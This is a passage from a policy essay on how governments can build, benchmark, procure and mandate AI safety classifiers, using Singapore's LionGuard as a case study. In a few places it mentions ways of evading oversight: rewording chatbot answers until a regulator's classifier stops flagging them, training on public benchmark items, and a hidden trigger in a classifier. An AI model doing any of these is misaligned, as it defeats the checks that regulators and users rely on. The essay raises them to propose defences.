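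A company can also install the regulator's classifier as its own output filter. If it withholds every answer that the classifier flags, the regulator's copy will flag nothing. The chatbot would be much safer, but about 30 of the original 313 violations would remain, and the audit would miss all of them. A less honest company could train its chatbot to reword harmful answers until the classifier no longer flagged them. A regulator can guard against both problems by adding a second classifier that it keeps private, and by having people read some answers that neither classifier flags.

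### LionGuard: a government classifier for Singapore

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has built and released LionGuard, a classifier for the way people in Singapore write. Singlish mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil words, and general filters miss many of its insults. In one example from *LionGuard* (2024), the first version of the classifier caught an insult that used "CECA", the name of a trade agreement with India that some Singaporeans use as a slur for Indians. OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective and Llama Guard missed it. But LionGuard missed a comment calling Malaysian residents "leeches", which OpenAI's service and Llama Guard caught.

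*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which sends each text to an OpenAI model. The model returns an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the text's meaning. A small classifier with 0.85 million parameters then turns those numbers into an overall verdict and scores for six kinds of harm, some with two levels of severity. GovTech can retrain this classifier on an ordinary processor in under two minutes.

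The table shows F1 scores on RabakBench, a set of local test sentences.

| Classifier | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 58.4 | 69.1 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | Not supported |
| OpenAI moderation service | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.6 | 73.0 |

LionGuard 2 also led in Malay and Chinese, with scores of 87.8 and 78.4, although the paper matches these scores to the languages differently in two tables. Members of the same team built RabakBench and used the same harm categories for the benchmark and the classifier, which probably gives LionGuard an advantage.

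Tan and colleagues' classifier performed much better when they trained it on local data. Its F1 averaged 80.3 with only comments from Singaporean forums, 45.3 with only public English datasets, and 81.5 with both. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to the Singlish ones lowered the Tamil score from 50.9 to 23.1, perhaps because the translations lost the insults. A public body that wants to help speakers of a neglected language should therefore pay people who speak it to collect and label real examples.

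LionGuard 2 is only partly open. Its licence allows only research and public-interest use, GovTech keeps most of the training data private for privacy and copyright reasons, and the released weights need OpenAI's closed embedding model. A hospital that used them would have to send every message to OpenAI, losing the privacy that often makes an open classifier attractive. The team tried downloadable embedding models, but the best of them, from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored only 61.4 on Singlish. A fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 scored 89.8 in a pilot test, compared with 85.8 for the OpenAI embeddings, but the fine-tuning took 16 hours on an expensive graphics processor. A government may find that expense reasonable if it wants to avoid depending on OpenAI.

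A government that trains a classifier also decides what counts as harm. LionGuard's misconduct category, for example, has a lower level for content that is "not socially acceptable" and a higher one for illegal content. This standard may be sensible for a chatbot on a tax website but would be troubling for private conversations. Singapore limits the version of LionGuard it hosts to government applications.

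Other public bodies have supported this kind of work. The state-backed Shanghai laboratory released AgentDoG, and the British government funded five child-safety prototypes. NVIDIA and its partners want governments to pay for shared datasets and tests. LionGuard's results suggest that such funding would help most in languages with little commercial value.

### Public benchmarks

A public benchmark lets buyers compare classifiers under the same rules, and a government can include groups in its benchmark that companies tend to overlook. For example, RabakBench showed that a service could score respectably in Singlish but be almost useless in Tamil.

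Developers can train on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, which may partly explain why Qwen3Guard did much worse on Young's new prompts than on public ones. If contracts or fines depended on benchmark scores, developers would have a stronger reason to train specifically for the benchmark.

China's standard requires monthly updates to the question bank to keep tests fresh. But providers prepare their own question banks for the assessment, so a company can choose questions that its model handles well. Under the European code, signatories may not train their models on outside evaluators' questions, or on the resulting answers, unless the evaluators agree.

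A public body could publish the rules, the labelling guide and a few hundred examples, and keep the rest of the test private. Developers would know what the test measures without having the answers. Each year the body could publish the old questions and write new ones. If a classifier did far better on the published examples than on equally difficult private ones, the body would have good reason to suspect that the developer had trained on the published examples.

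### Conditions in public contracts

A public agency can require a good filter in its contracts with suppliers, and refuse to pay if the filter fails, without needing a new law. Singapore's government offers LionGuard, a classifier for local slang, through a central platform so that agencies don't each have to find and test their own.

The contract should set maximum error rates for the classifier on the agency's own golden set. If it only requires "appropriate guardrails", a supplier can install a classifier and set the threshold so high that it almost never blocks anything. The contract should also let the agency replace the classifier without replacing the chatbot, and require a new test whenever the supplier changes the model, the policy or the threshold.

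Strict minimum scores can also cause trouble. Suppose Singapore required an F1 of at least 80 on RabakBench in Singlish and Tamil. LionGuard 2 would pass in Singlish, but none of the eight systems that Tan and colleagues tested would pass in Tamil. The government would have to abandon the project, ignore its own rule or leave Tamil speakers out. It would do better to accept a lower score for now, have people review more of the Tamil messages, and pay for better data.

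Agencies also need to know which models their suppliers use. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that a US government website used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. A contract could require suppliers to name every model in the product, including the classifier.

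### Legal protection for testing and disclosure

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Outside testers are the best candidates for one, because the terms of commercial moderation services can restrict adversarial testing.

The European code offers some protection to people who test the most capable models. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who don't disrupt the service, misuse private data or threaten anyone with their findings. A company normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. A law could extend similar terms to anyone who tests a commercial classifier. Some people might use research as a cover for finding ways past the classifier, but conditions like the code's could exclude many of them.

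Companies that publish their own error rates may also need protection. Rodriguez and colleagues say that fear of criticism or legal liability discourages companies from disclosing how well their child-safety classifiers work. A law could stop courts from treating a published error rate as proof of negligence. The protection should end if a company finds a serious problem and does nothing about it.

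It would be much riskier to protect a company merely for installing a recognised classifier. The easiest way to qualify would be to install one, set a lenient threshold and never check the results.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a different safe harbour, for open weights, to help American developers compete with Chinese ones. It would mainly affect the release of general-purpose models. A government could protect people who test classifiers without adopting this safe harbour.

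### Requiring a classifier by law

A mandate to run safety filters covers companies that would otherwise skip them to save money, and it keeps careful companies from losing business to competitors that don't filter. China's standard comes closest to a general mandate, because it calls for every public generative AI service to screen what users type.

The main danger of naming a particular tool in law is that the law will outlast the tool. If Singapore had required everyone to use the first LionGuard, companies might still be running a classifier that scores 58 on Singlish, while LionGuard 2 scores 88. Part of that gap comes from a change in the harm categories, but a real law would face the same problem when its rules changed. Automatic upgrades could also leave some users with less protection, because LionGuard 2 scores slightly lower than its predecessor in Tamil.

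A legislature that required a specific classifier might not control it. LionGuard 2, for example, relies on an OpenAI embedding model and would need retraining if OpenAI changed or withdrew that model. A European law that required Llama Guard 4 would force companies based in the EU to build with a model that Meta's terms appear to bar them from building with. Requiring a single classifier would also give every service the same blind spots.

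A mandate also can't do much about people who run a model privately. Under China's standard, services that run on a user's own device should include a module that checks generated text, stores safety logs and receives updates when the device is online. A provider can build this into a phone app, but someone who downloads the weights and writes their own software can leave it out.

Lawmakers can avoid most of these problems by requiring a result and letting companies choose the tool. A rule might limit how often a service gives harmful answers and how often it refuses reasonable requests, with separate limits for each major language. Independent auditors would have to measure both rates, using people as well as classifiers. Such audits cost more than checking whether a company has installed an approved product, and small companies might need help to pay for them.

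Even when accuracy is measured well, a mandate can require companies to enforce a bad rule. A classifier that accurately detected the first risk on China's list would be an effective tool for suppressing political dissent. Lawmakers have to decide whether anyone should enforce a rule before asking how accurately companies must enforce it.

### Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models

Some proposals in Washington could change which classifiers American companies are willing to use. The Trump administration has considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. Reuters reports that the aim is to discourage use of these models without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, and that it isn't clear whether the idea is gaining support. Two House committee chairmen are also investigating American companies' use of Chinese models.

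*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials have also discussed stronger measures, such as limits on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. As of October, the government had not added any of the open-weight developers to that list over allegations that they had copied American models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

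These proposals are aimed at general-purpose models, but many safety classifiers come from Chinese developers or are built on their models. Alibaba makes Qwen3Guard, UniGuard is a fine-tuned version of it, and PolyGuard-Qwen and urtho's child-safety classifier are built on Qwen models. A company that runs an American chatbot might still have to disclose that its safety filter uses a Chinese model.

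It is unclear whether a disclosure rule would cover a classifier that someone outside China had fine-tuned from a Chinese model. The congressional investigation suggests that it might, because the chairmen wrote to the maker of the coding tool Cursor about a model it had built on Moonshot's Kimi. If the rule did cover such classifiers, a company might replace an accurate one with a worse one to avoid the label. Alternatives include gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral and Llama Guard.

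The security concerns are weaker for a classifier than for an agent. A classifier that runs on a company's own machines and returns only a score can't send data to China by itself. It could still have a hidden trigger that makes it pass certain messages, or have learned a political bias from its training data. Qwen3Guard, for instance, has a category for politically sensitive topics. A company can test for bias with messages about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. A hidden trigger is much harder to find, so an agency whose adversaries include foreign governments has good reason to choose another classifier.

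Blocking access would be difficult in any case. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls on open weights work only at the right chokepoints. Anyone who already has Qwen3Guard could keep running it, although a company that obeyed the law might have to stop and might lose access to new versions that fixed known mistakes. A government that wants to restrict powerful Chinese models could exempt small classifiers, or at least give companies time to test a replacement, so that they don't have to run their chatbots without a filter.
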